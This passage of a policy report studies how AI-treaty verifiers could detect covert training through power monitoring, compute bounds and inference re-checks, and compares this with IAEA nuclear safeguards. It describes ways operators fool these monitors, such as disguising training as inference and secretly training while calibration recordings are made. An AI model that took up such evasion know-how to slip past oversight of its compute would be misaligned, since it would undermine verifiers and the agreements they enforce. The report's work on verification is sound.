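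The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. The chip generated text for less than half an hour without a false alarm, which is too short a time to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour (the 95% upper bound). The experiment therefore measured the detection rate for one way of hiding training fairly precisely, but its estimate of the false-alarm rate for the work that data centers mostly do is very imprecise.

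An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, correctly, since its rule is to flag any undeclared work. He compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in the IAEA's glossary, which inspectors should investigate before they accuse anyone.

### Watching a whole site

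In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on the site's supply could detect this pattern. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated the power readings. They adapted a model that other researchers had built to study the electricity grid for the training readings, and built their own model for inference.

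Each test used 200 five-minute traces from a site with one dominant training run and 200 from a site with inference in its place. A real run's rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so the team's test looks for the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually. When set to give false alarms on 1% of traces from compliant sites, it detected 96% to 100% of training runs, depending on how far the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

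A fairly basic meter could be enough, but it would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

A 1% false-alarm rate is less impressive when the verifier checks every five minutes, since a compliant site would trigger about three false alarms a day. The team therefore combined the evidence from successive windows. They compared each window with 5,000 simulated windows from compliant sites, and if a fraction p of those looked at least as suspicious, they multiplied a running total by

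1 / (2√p).

A window among the most suspicious 1% multiplies the total by five, while a typical one, with p at 0.5, shrinks it by about 30%. At a compliant site, the multiplier averages about one, and if the windows are independent, the total has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 1,000. A single window can multiply the total by at most about 35, so an alarm takes at least two windows, or ten minutes.

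In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test raised three false alarms. It caught the strongest evasion the team found in 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In small-scale training, that evasion needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. The test caught the next strongest evasion in 95% of runs within three hours and in every run within six.

Detection within a day is fast compared with GPT-4's three months of training. For the strongest evasion, though, the detection probability levels off at roughly 87%. Watching for longer would hardly raise it, because nearly all the runs that went undetected for the day became, on average, no more suspicious under this test as time went on.

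None of these researchers adopted a target like the IAEA's. Kimpson and the simulation team each chose a false-alarm rate and reported the resulting detection rate, without specifying what detection rate would be good enough. They also didn't define a violation by its size in FLOP. Kimpson counted a single complete update of the model's weights within five seconds as training.

### How much computing a meter can rule out

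Many proposals limit the computing used in a training run, so a verifier would also want to know how much computing a chip had done. Every operation uses energy, which suggests that an energy meter could provide an upper bound. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how tight that bound would be on Nvidia's A100 and found it very loose.

The trouble is that the energy cost of an operation varies. For work in one common number format, the team measured costs from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the data. A prover whose declared work is cheap can spend the energy it saves on hidden work, and the total will still look honest. The team calculated the most work that could be hidden, as a share of what the chip could do if it ran declared work all the time:

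β = the smaller of h(r₁ − r₀)/c + b and (1 − h)γ.

The first expression is the energy limit. In it, h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation uses, and c is the least energy a hidden operation uses, which the team put at 0.51 picojoules. The term b, about 0.26, covers uncertainty about how much power the chip draws for anything other than computing. The second expression is the capacity limit, since hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor γ is 2 because hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast.

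As declared work increases, a cheat can hide more energy use but has less chip time for hidden work. The worst case for the verifier comes when declared work uses 42% of capacity. At that point β is 1.16, meaning the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format.

The 116% upper limit is cautious because it assumes that every quantity takes the value most helpful to the cheat at once, which may be impossible. The team also ran real pairs of honest and cheating workloads that used the same total energy, and hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The true worst case on this chip is therefore at least 41% and, according to the team's measurements, at most 116%.

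Additional knowledge reduces the limit considerably. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic workloads the team measured | 7.1% |
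| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

Even the second row requires the verifier to observe the chip's clock speed independently, which no verifier can do today. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that, without this ability, re-running the work would leave the limit at around 100%. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about what the cheat would want to compute.

These percentages are closer to a detection threshold than to a detection probability. If a cheating run uses as much energy as an honest one, a check on total energy will flag it no more often than the honest run. Repeating GPT-4's training would take about half a percent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even if the 5.9% figure held across the whole fleet, the hidden work would be about 12 times too small for the meter to rule out.

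The site-level simulation did much better because its task was different: detecting whether many chips were training together. A rhythm in the power draw can reveal this, but not whether the run has exceeded a legal limit. The rhythm might therefore be enough to verify a ban on all large-scale training at a site. If an agreement allowed training up to a certain size, the verifier would need to estimate the amount of computing, and power measurements are much weaker for that purpose.

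### From one chip to a data center

Experiments have produced very little evidence at scales between a single chip and a whole site. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight data-center chips and detected at least 99.6% of training spread across several chips. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp each used one H200. The site-level results come from a simulation. No version of the energy limit covers many chips, because a prover could choose how to divide the declared work among them.

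Results seem to transfer fairly well between similar chips. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to one type of data-center chip and tested it on another, its accuracy was consistently above 90%. But a classifier fitted to consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-center ones. When the fitting included recordings from the type of chip being tested, the classifier identified every undisguised run correctly. A verifier would therefore be wise to collect recordings from every type of chip it expects to monitor, which it could do before any agreement.

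A method can perform poorly on a different set-up even when the chip is the same model. Kimpson fitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to their published recordings and applied them to his own. The version fitted to disguised training detected all three runs in which he hid training alongside inference, but it also flagged every window in which his chip was processing prompts, a permitted activity. The version fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the hidden runs completely. Differences in equipment may explain some of this, since his copy of the method reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings.

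Permitted work also changes from one day to the next. When Kimpson fitted a detector to about four minutes of text generation from a single day, it wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days. His main detector, fitted to several days of recordings, did much better. A commercial data center would serve many models under changing demand, and he didn't test how many more recordings that would require.

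False-alarm rates probably transfer worst from experiments to real sites, because they depend on everything innocent that a site might do. In the simulation, Kimpson and colleagues invented the inference workload and couldn't check it against a real facility. They point out that large batches of inference might have a rhythm like that of training. On a real A100, they also found that the chip's power management produced a rhythm within the range their test searches. They expect this rhythm to fade relative to that of training when many chips run together, but nobody has measured whether it does.

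The size of the hidden run matters too. In most of the simulations, it accounted for 90% of the AI power at the site. The team reduced its share to as little as 20% and still caught every run. But a repeat of GPT-4's training would need only about 8% of a site with 100,000 H100s, and the team didn't test a run that small.

All of this could be measured at existing data centers. The team used a grid model from other researchers, who couldn't check it in detail because companies don't share site-level measurements. Collecting the missing evidence therefore requires access to data centers, which a company could grant without waiting for a treaty.

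### From known evasions to a state's

A state can choose whichever published evasion works best, so unless the verifier improves the detector, the detection probability against that state can't be higher than the worst result in the tests. For Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, the worst result is 43%, compared with a headline accuracy of 98.2%. The probability could be lower still if the state finds a better evasion.

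Classifiers have more trouble with new evasions than with new AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected 86–100% of training under the most difficult disguise when its fitting data included that disguise but not the model, and only 48–88% when the data included the model but not the disguise. Testing on disguises left out of the fitting data is a sensible way to simulate unexpected evasions, but the same few people invented all of these disguises, and a government laboratory might devise quite different ones.

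The signature check is a promising response because it doesn't depend on a list of tricks. However, Kimpson didn't tune his evasions against the detector, and his recordings didn't include the disguise that the earlier classifiers handled worst. The check also relies on recordings of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. A cheating operator could target these recordings by secretly training while the verifier makes them.

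Kimpson set a monitor's alarm level using 340 windows of permitted work. When 18 windows of training were added to this set, detection of one hidden run fell from 100% to zero. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms on permitted work, so a verifier looking only at the false-alarm rate would have thought it had improved.

A verifier who tested the monitor by running some known training would have been falsely reassured in this case, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only the kind that looked most like permitted work. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recordings and to test the monitor with examples that resemble permitted work as closely as the cheating they fear would.

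Even successful evasion slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed it by 28–69% on the models for which they give figures. A slowdown of that size would matter a lot to a company in a commercial race, but a state with spare chips might accept it. The 93% penalty in the site-level simulation comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether it would hold for a frontier model.

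### From a laboratory rate to millions of checks a day

A verifier could also check declared inference by re-running some of it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, to stop thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a data center by hiding them in the model's answers. A trusted server repeats the calculation with the same prompt and random seed, then checks whether the model would plausibly have chosen each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer.

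The answers don't always match, because small differences in hardware and software can change the arithmetic. The method therefore estimates how likely each token is given these differences, and flags the unlikely ones. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, it reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. The team estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

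The false-alarm rate for this result is unclear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The discrepancy is probably a slip. Rinberg and colleagues also describe a closely related test that can distinguish a model from a compressed copy within 300 tokens. Its score is above 0.999, which means it would rate a random output from the compressed copy as more suspicious than a random genuine output over 99.9% of the time.

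The share of answers that the verifier must re-run depends on how many false answers a violation would involve, as with Cankaya's random audits of jobs. The table assumes that a company produces a billion answers a day, that the verifier wants a 90% detection probability, and that re-running a false answer always exposes it. It applies each of the two false-alarm rates to whole answers.

| False answers in a day | Share to re-run | Answers re-run a day | False alarms a day at 0.01% | False alarms a day at 1% |
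|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 23 million | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.023% | 230,000 | 23 | 2,300 |
| 1 million | 0.00023% | 2,300 | 0.2 | 23 |

Catching a large violation takes very little re-running, and at the lower false-alarm rate, inspectors could investigate every alarm. Catching 100 false answers would take 10,000 times as many checks as catching a million and produce 10,000 times as many false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate for a whole answer could be higher than either column assumes, because the method scores each token separately and could err on any of the many tokens in a long answer.

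Baker and colleagues warn that random sampling would probably miss some ways of faking a record of a computation, because they leave discrepancies at only a few points. Re-running the computation also shows only that the declared program produces the claimed result, so the verifier needs further rules to ensure that the prover couldn't have obtained the same record without doing the work.

Monitoring chips continuously involves even more checks. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% held for every 30-second window, a chip never used for training would raise about 88 false alarms a day. Kimpson's rate of one every 8.8 hours is much lower, but 100,000 chips would still raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and act only when many chips raised alarms at the same time, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has measured how often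 false alarms coincide.

A single meter for each site is easier to manage. If a verifier had 1,000 such meters and restarted the simulated test every day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm a day across all sites. The verifier could investigate that many, provided that real sites resemble the simulated ones.

Researchers could measure very low false-alarm rates without waiting years. Suppose a verifier can tolerate ten false alarms a day from 100,000 chips, which is an average of one per chip every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this standard would take about 30,000 chip-days without a false alarm, which 1,000 chips could provide in a month. This calculation assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent, which could easily be wrong. A software update that changed how every chip handled permitted work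 might set off thousands of alarms at once, so the trial would have to include a few ordinary updates.

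## Whether a search for hidden data centers can be given a probability

A verifier can put a power meter only on a data center it knows about. Finding an undeclared one would take satellite images, sales records, intercepted messages and informants, and probably some luck. Nobody has run such a search repeatedly against real hidden sites and counted the successes. Any detection probability for such a search is therefore a judgment or the output of a model, unlike the rates researchers have measured on declared chips.

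### No list to sample from

Shavit's sampling formula covers only registered chips, so it can't help find hidden ones. The verifier could search places instead, but it has no complete list of those either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, there is no comprehensive public database of data centers, and the unofficial lists vary in completeness. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may lack clear visual signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts, which is below that range.

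The lack of a list also makes the false-alarm rate hard to define, because nobody knows how many innocent sites the searchers would have to consider. The same catalogue cites an estimate of about 500 data centers larger than 10 megawatts worldwide. If searchers wrongly suspected 1% of them and had a 50% chance of spotting a single hidden site, only about one alarm in 11 would be true. Warehouses and factories mistaken for data centers could add many more false alarms.

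Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many things a search has missed by running two searches and comparing the results. Suppose one team finds 400 data centers and another finds 300, with 240 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's sites. If the searches were independent, it presumably found 60% of all sites, so there are about 500 and the two teams together missed 40. This could work well for ordinary data centers. But a site that its owner wants to keep secret would tend to escape both teams without changing how much their lists overlap, so the estimate would not count it.

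Researchers who compare search methods have mostly ranked them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 mechanisms, including a group for finding covert projects, based on "an informal assessment" of their costs and benefits. A ranking can help a government decide what to fund first, but it doesn't give the probability that a method will find a hidden project, which could be low even for the best one.

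Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities of four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a facility of the largest size would be hard to conceal, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence. This judgment is compatible with a detection probability of either 60% or 99%. They add that the smallest facility a search could find depends on what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods, which is hard to estimate from public information. Some agencies may have better estimates than any outside researcher, but a government relying on a rival's secret estimate could not check it.

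### Counting chips that nobody recorded

A verifier could subtract the number of chips it has located from the number made, instead of searching for buildings. The remainder would be the most chips that any hidden project could have. Attempts to measure chip smuggling show how uncertain that remainder can be.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The upper figure is more than five times the lower. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

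Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations that allege chips left the legal supply chain. The allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, so Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated ones, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling.

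The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI then scaled the result up to include chips that buyers obtained without going through these sellers.

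In both cases, a computer repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of possible totals.

| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving the legal supply chain | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

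The combined interval is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged draws from the two distributions, so a high draw from one often offset a low draw from the other. This is reasonable to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. But the methods share some evidence, since a few of the press reports cover the same chips both leaving the supply chain and reaching buyers.

The biggest uncertainty in the first method is the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI assumed 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, although a footnote gives the upper figure as 60%. If 100,000 smuggled chips have been detected, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 400,000 at 25%, and a million at 10%. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

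A verifier therefore can't use the smuggling estimate to work out how often smugglers get caught, because Epoch AI had to assume that rate before it could estimate the number of chips.

Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million, but he built on an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled its sales method on the same work. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS described the data as patchy and likely unreliable.

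Many smuggled chips may be doing ordinary commercial work rather than serving a secret government project. An agreement might make them easier to count if it gave their owners a safe way to declare them. Until then, a verifier trying to account for all of China's chips would start with an uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents, enough for a very large hidden project.

### A model of a secret project

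The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, tried to model a covert AI project directly. In its scenario *Plan A*, published in July 2026, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, and the United States and China agree to move their AI chips to sites that each can inspect. A supplement considers how much computing power a government could withhold from these sites.

The supplement's estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The 80% interval for how much of the world's AI computing power China could then acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4%. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world total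 is about 200 million, a share of 0.25%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, reports a simpler figure. It says the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centers and customer records would lead to the rest. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the 80% interval, so it seems to be a cautious planning assumption. (How large a share the parties could tolerate is a separate judgment.)

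The range describes how much China could divert and depends on what counts as an alarm. If the United States acted on ambiguous evidence instead of waiting for clear evidence, China could presumably divert less without being caught, but the United States would also falsely accuse China more often.

The scenario also covers the search for a project after it has started. By 2040, governments are very confident that no secret project exists, because lie detectors and ways to check AI systems without exposing their secrets have improved. Even without these tools, by the scenario's estimate, governments would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, though this is less certain. As with Wasil and colleagues' proposal, "very likely" could mean anything from perhaps 80% to 99%.

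Larsen (2026), one of the authors, wrote in a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects. He said they were still substantially uncertain and thought more work could improve the analysis significantly.

Averaging such intuitions can be misleading when a search lasts for years. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose half of a team thinks a yearly search has a 90% chance of finding the project, and the other half thinks it has a 10% chance. The average is 50%, and if each yearly search independently had that chance, ten years of searching would almost certainly find the project. But if one half of the team is right and nobody knows which, the chance of finding it within ten years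 is only about 83%. Almost all of the remaining 17% is the chance that the pessimists are right and all ten searches fail.

### Four ways to estimate a nuclear search

Nuclear researchers have faced the same problem for longer, because a state can build a secret enrichment plant almost anywhere on its territory. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues wanted a number because the IAEA has to divide its budget between checking declared plants and looking for secret ones. The IAEA can calculate how well its checks of declared plants work, but without a comparable figure for its searches, it is hard to justify any particular division.

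In one model, a state chooses between complying and following one of several routes to a bomb. Each step of a route has some chance of escaping detection. If these chances are independent, multiplying them gives the chance of escaping detection altogether, so a state following a route with two steps that each have a 50% chance of detection would be caught 75% of the time.

The state then compares what it expects from each option. If it gains G from undetected cheating and loses L if caught, cheating at a detection probability of p is worth G(1 − p) − Lp on average. Complying costs it fK, where f is the false-alarm rate and K is the harm an honest state suffers from a false alarm. Complying is therefore better if

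p > (G + fK) / (G + L).

Without false alarms, this is the earlier condition for deterring a cheat who loses the gain when caught. If G is 10, L is 50 and K is 20, a 5% false-alarm rate raises the required detection probability from 16.7% to 18.3%.

The model can also be used to recommend how to divide a budget, but only if someone supplies detection probabilities for the secret steps. Listner and colleagues call estimating these probabilities an unsolved task and offer four approaches as a starting point for discussion.

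The simplest way to estimate the probability is to argue by analogy. A full set of checks at declared plants can reach a 90% detection probability, so an analyst could assume that a full set of checks for undeclared plants does too. With half the checks, the figure falls to 45%. Listner and colleagues concede that these numbers would be practically impossible to validate, and there is no obvious reason why searching a country should work as well as measuring containers. Epoch AI also argues by analogy when it uses tax evasion and fraud, but those crimes at least involve people who are trying to stay hidden.

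A Bayesian approach starts with the signs that a secret plant would leave. An IAEA catalogue of nuclear processes lists these signs and how likely each is to appear. Experts would estimate how often they appear in states without a secret plant. Analysts could then calculate the probability that a state has one, given the signs they had seen, and raise an alarm if that probability passed a chosen level. Working through every possible combination of signs would give the detection probability.

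Suppose three independent signs each have an 80% chance of appearing if the state has a secret plant and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Analysts raise an alarm when the probability of a plant passes 50%. The table shows how the result depends on the probability they assigned before looking.

| Probability assigned before looking | Signs needed for an alarm | Detection probability | False-alarm rate |
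|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All three | 51% | 0.1% |
| 10% | At least two | 90% | 2.8% |

Both rows use the same evidence and alarm level, but the more suspicious analysts catch far more secret plants and make 28 times as many false accusations. Listner and colleagues don't know how to choose the initial probability. Treating states equally would mean using the same probability for each, which they say hardly reflects reality.

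Analysts could estimate the probability without relying on initial suspicions by dividing the number of past violations that inspectors detected by the number of all known violations. Listner and colleagues like the simplicity of this approach but note that there are few cases. If inspectors had detected four of five known violations, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to over 99%. The count also includes only violations that someone eventually discovered. If five more had stayed secret, the true figure would be 40%.

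The last approach divides intelligence work into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on information. An analyst estimates the chance of losing the crucial evidence at each stage and combines the five estimates. If each stage loses it 10% of the time, the whole process misses 41% of violations. This helps show which stage to improve, but the analyst still has to estimate the five error rates.

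### Targets for effort

For undeclared nuclear activities, the IAEA seems to have been moving towards targets for how often it searches rather than how likely a search is to succeed. Its published detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% are for sampling declared material. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, wrote that the agency's presentations suggested it would set targets for how often staff carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, field visits. Those presentations described unfinished work, so the agency may have adopted something different later.

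Arno, who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, applied this idea to several fictional states with different levels of nuclear capability. Only some had accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. For each state, she illustrated how to choose the frequency, depth and focus of the searches and which signs to follow up first.

The frequency of searches gives a detection probability only if someone knows how likely each search is to succeed. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of finding a secret plant, four analyses a year would have a 34% chance of finding it within the year, and 12 would have a 72% chance. If analysts kept looking at the same satellite pictures and missing the same clue, the extra eight analyses would barely raise the chance of finding it.

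Targets for effort suit an international agency because its managers can check whether staff did the work. They also don't have to tell a member state how likely they think it is to be cheating, as the Bayesian approach would require. A government deciding whether to sign an AI agreement has less reason to be satisfied with such targets, since a verifier could meet every one and still have little chance of finding a hidden data center.

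### When a judgment is good enough

A rough judgment can be enough to make a decision. Suppose experts think a search has a 30% to 70% chance of finding a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents in time, and a violator would gain 10 from the project and keep that gain even if caught. If the violator would lose 50 by being caught, a detection probability above 20% is enough to deter it, so the whole range is high enough. If it would lose only 12, the probability must be above 83%, so the whole range is too low. A more precise estimate would matter only if the threshold fell inside the range, as it would with a loss of 20, which puts the threshold at 50%.

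A government that signs an agreement without estimating how likely a search is to find hidden data centers is still assuming that the search will work well enough. A written estimate lets others see and challenge that assumption. Without one, a government might also take a 95% detection probability measured for declared sites as the figure for the whole agreement.

Experts seldom learn whether these judgments are accurate. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out soon afterward whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can tell whether 70% was about right. A search that finds no hidden data center may have missed one, or there may have been none to find, so an expert could be badly overconfident for a whole career without finding out.

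Measured detection rates are easier to challenge than expert estimates. Kimpson described the chip, the model and the ways of hiding training in his experiment, so another laboratory could repeat the test and perhaps get a worse result. If one expert gives a search a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center and another gives it 80%, there may be no experiment that would settle the disagreement. Advocates could therefore choose whichever figure supported their preferred policy, as both sides of the test-ban debate did with muffled explosions.

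Researchers could make the judgments more accountable by testing the experts who make them on searches with known answers. Companies could give a referee the locations of their unannounced data centers, and the experts could predict how many a team of searchers would find. The searchers' success rate would probably be an upper limit for deliberately hidden sites of the same size, because the companies in the test wouldn't be trying hard to hide theirs. Researchers could also count the buildings the searchers wrongly flagged, which would be the first real evidence about false alarms.

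Experts' estimate of the probability is better than none if it is a range, applies to a project of a stated size over a stated period, and shows where the experts disagreed. Governments should ask for estimates from the agreement's opponents as well as its designers. A single figure from one team is more dangerous, because once someone combines it with measured rates, nobody can tell from the result that its most important input was a guess.

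## How nuclear inspectors came to state numbers

Nuclear inspectors worked for fifteen years without official detection probabilities. The IAEA made the first inspection under its own system in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, but its advisers didn't propose values for its detection goals until 1977, seven years after the treaty those values serve came into force. Seismologists preparing for a ban on nuclear tests, by contrast, spent two decades testing a detection network before the treaty of 1996. These precedents differ, so AI researchers who give no numbers before an agreement exists aren't breaking with any settled practice.

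### A model agreement without figures

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear material. A committee open to every IAEA member worked out what this would involve between June 1970 and March 1971. Nearly 50 states took part in its 82 meetings. The objective in the resulting model agreement was the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence "by the risk of early detection", as quoted in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). The committee put no figures on "timely", "significant" or "risk".

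In *Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971), five negotiators described the committee's work soon after it ended. One of them, Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, wanted inspectors to evaluate flows of nuclear material statistically, at a set confidence level, using objective criteria that applied equally to every state. He wrote that the technical experts and IAEA staff had not had enough time to agree on what some of the principles meant, and that delegates sometimes understood the same text differently.

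None of the five mentions a government that opposed stating a detection probability. They were celebrating a success, so their silence is only weak evidence that no government did. The disputes they recall were about cost, commercial secrets and how often inspectors could visit. Ungerer, who represented West Germany, says industrial countries feared that inspections would hold back their nuclear industries while the states with nuclear weapons escaped inspection.

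The committee dealt with this partly by limiting the inspectors' time. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission explained that the committee set maximum amounts of routine inspection, in man-days or man-years. These ranged from one inspection a year at a small research reactor to continuous access at a large plant handling plutonium.

Limiting inspectors' time also limits the detection probability, whether or not anyone calculates it. In the earlier example of a store with 1,000 containers, of which a thief empties 16, an inspector who has time to measure only 43 has at most a 50% chance of detecting the theft. The negotiators who bargained over staff time were therefore making a political choice about risk, much as Washington and Moscow had when they argued over three or seven visits. This supports the view that acceptable risk is for governments to decide, but they may decide it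 without realizing what risk they have accepted. The same would happen with an AI agreement that fixed the number of chip inspections a year, unless someone worked out the probability.

The IAEA cites a United Nations report of October 1967 for its estimate that a bomb takes 8 kg of plutonium. That report came out more than two years before the committee first met, so ignorance of bomb physics doesn't explain why the agreement had no detection threshold.

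### Numbers from an advisory group

In 1975, the IAEA set up the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how SAGSI went through the agreement's objective and identified the four quantities that make up a detection goal. One of them, the false-alarm rate, doesn't appear in the objective, so the experts must have recognised that it was needed.

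In 1977, SAGSI proposed values that included a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm rate below 5%. It called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The IAEA later acknowledged that nobody could deduce such values from physics or engineering, and that the choice had to involve policy. SAGSI's experts proposed figures anyway, and an AI researcher who considers acceptable risk a political question could do the same, since governments remain free to reject a proposal.

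The values also rest on a threat model in which a state has already built secret facilities for processing the material, practised with substitutes, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The IAEA's detection times depend on this cautious planning assumption, which doesn't imply that any particular state has done these things. AI researchers could make a similar assumption without waiting for governments to agree on who is likely to cheat.

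Inspectors then adapted the guidelines to each type of plant. At a typical research reactor, they aimed to detect a single missing fuel assembly, which normally holds no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, far less than the significant quantity of 25 kg. At a few plants handling large amounts of low-enriched uranium, they had to accept a threshold of up to five significant quantities because of measurement errors. Carlson and colleagues recount that by the early 1980s the IAEA was assessing every facility against its targets and reporting the results to its governing board each year.

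The numbers never became part of the agreement. The IAEA first published them for a wide readership in a 1980 glossary, and it still states in the 2022 edition that the glossary has no legal status and isn't meant to settle disputes about what an agreement means.

### Targets that large plants could not meet

*Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) argues that the IAEA can't meet its own targets at plants that handle plutonium as a powder or a liquid, where some of it sticks to the equipment or ends up in scrap. At large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the expected measurement uncertainty is about 1%. Japan's Rokkasho plant is planned to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. One percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

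The IAEA has a formula for the smallest loss that its accounting can be expected to find. It requires a 95% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the errors follow a bell curve and only apparent losses count, the alarm has to be set 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and the true loss has to be another 1.645 above the alarm. This gives

smallest detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645)σ ≈ 3.3σ,

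where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. For a plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year, Kuperman and colleagues put the result at 246 kg. That implies a σ of about 75 kg, from which the chance of catching a smaller theft follows.

| Plutonium taken over a year | In significant quantities | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | 15 | 50% |
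| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

The same alarm would go off 5% of the time at a plant where no plutonium had been stolen, so the yearly accounts are hardly better than chance at detecting the theft of one bomb's worth.

The IAEA responded by adopting a more relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what existing instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency should have improved its inspections instead of lowering the standard to suit them.

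Detection times caused similar trouble. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but a full inventory requires shutting the plant down and often takes longer than that. The IAEA pointed out that a plant inventoried that often would never produce anything. The agency's present goal for separated plutonium is one month. Cochran finds this puzzling, since a month is longer than the bomb-maker needs and still too short for diplomatic pressure to work. He adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require because of tight budgets and resistance from member states.

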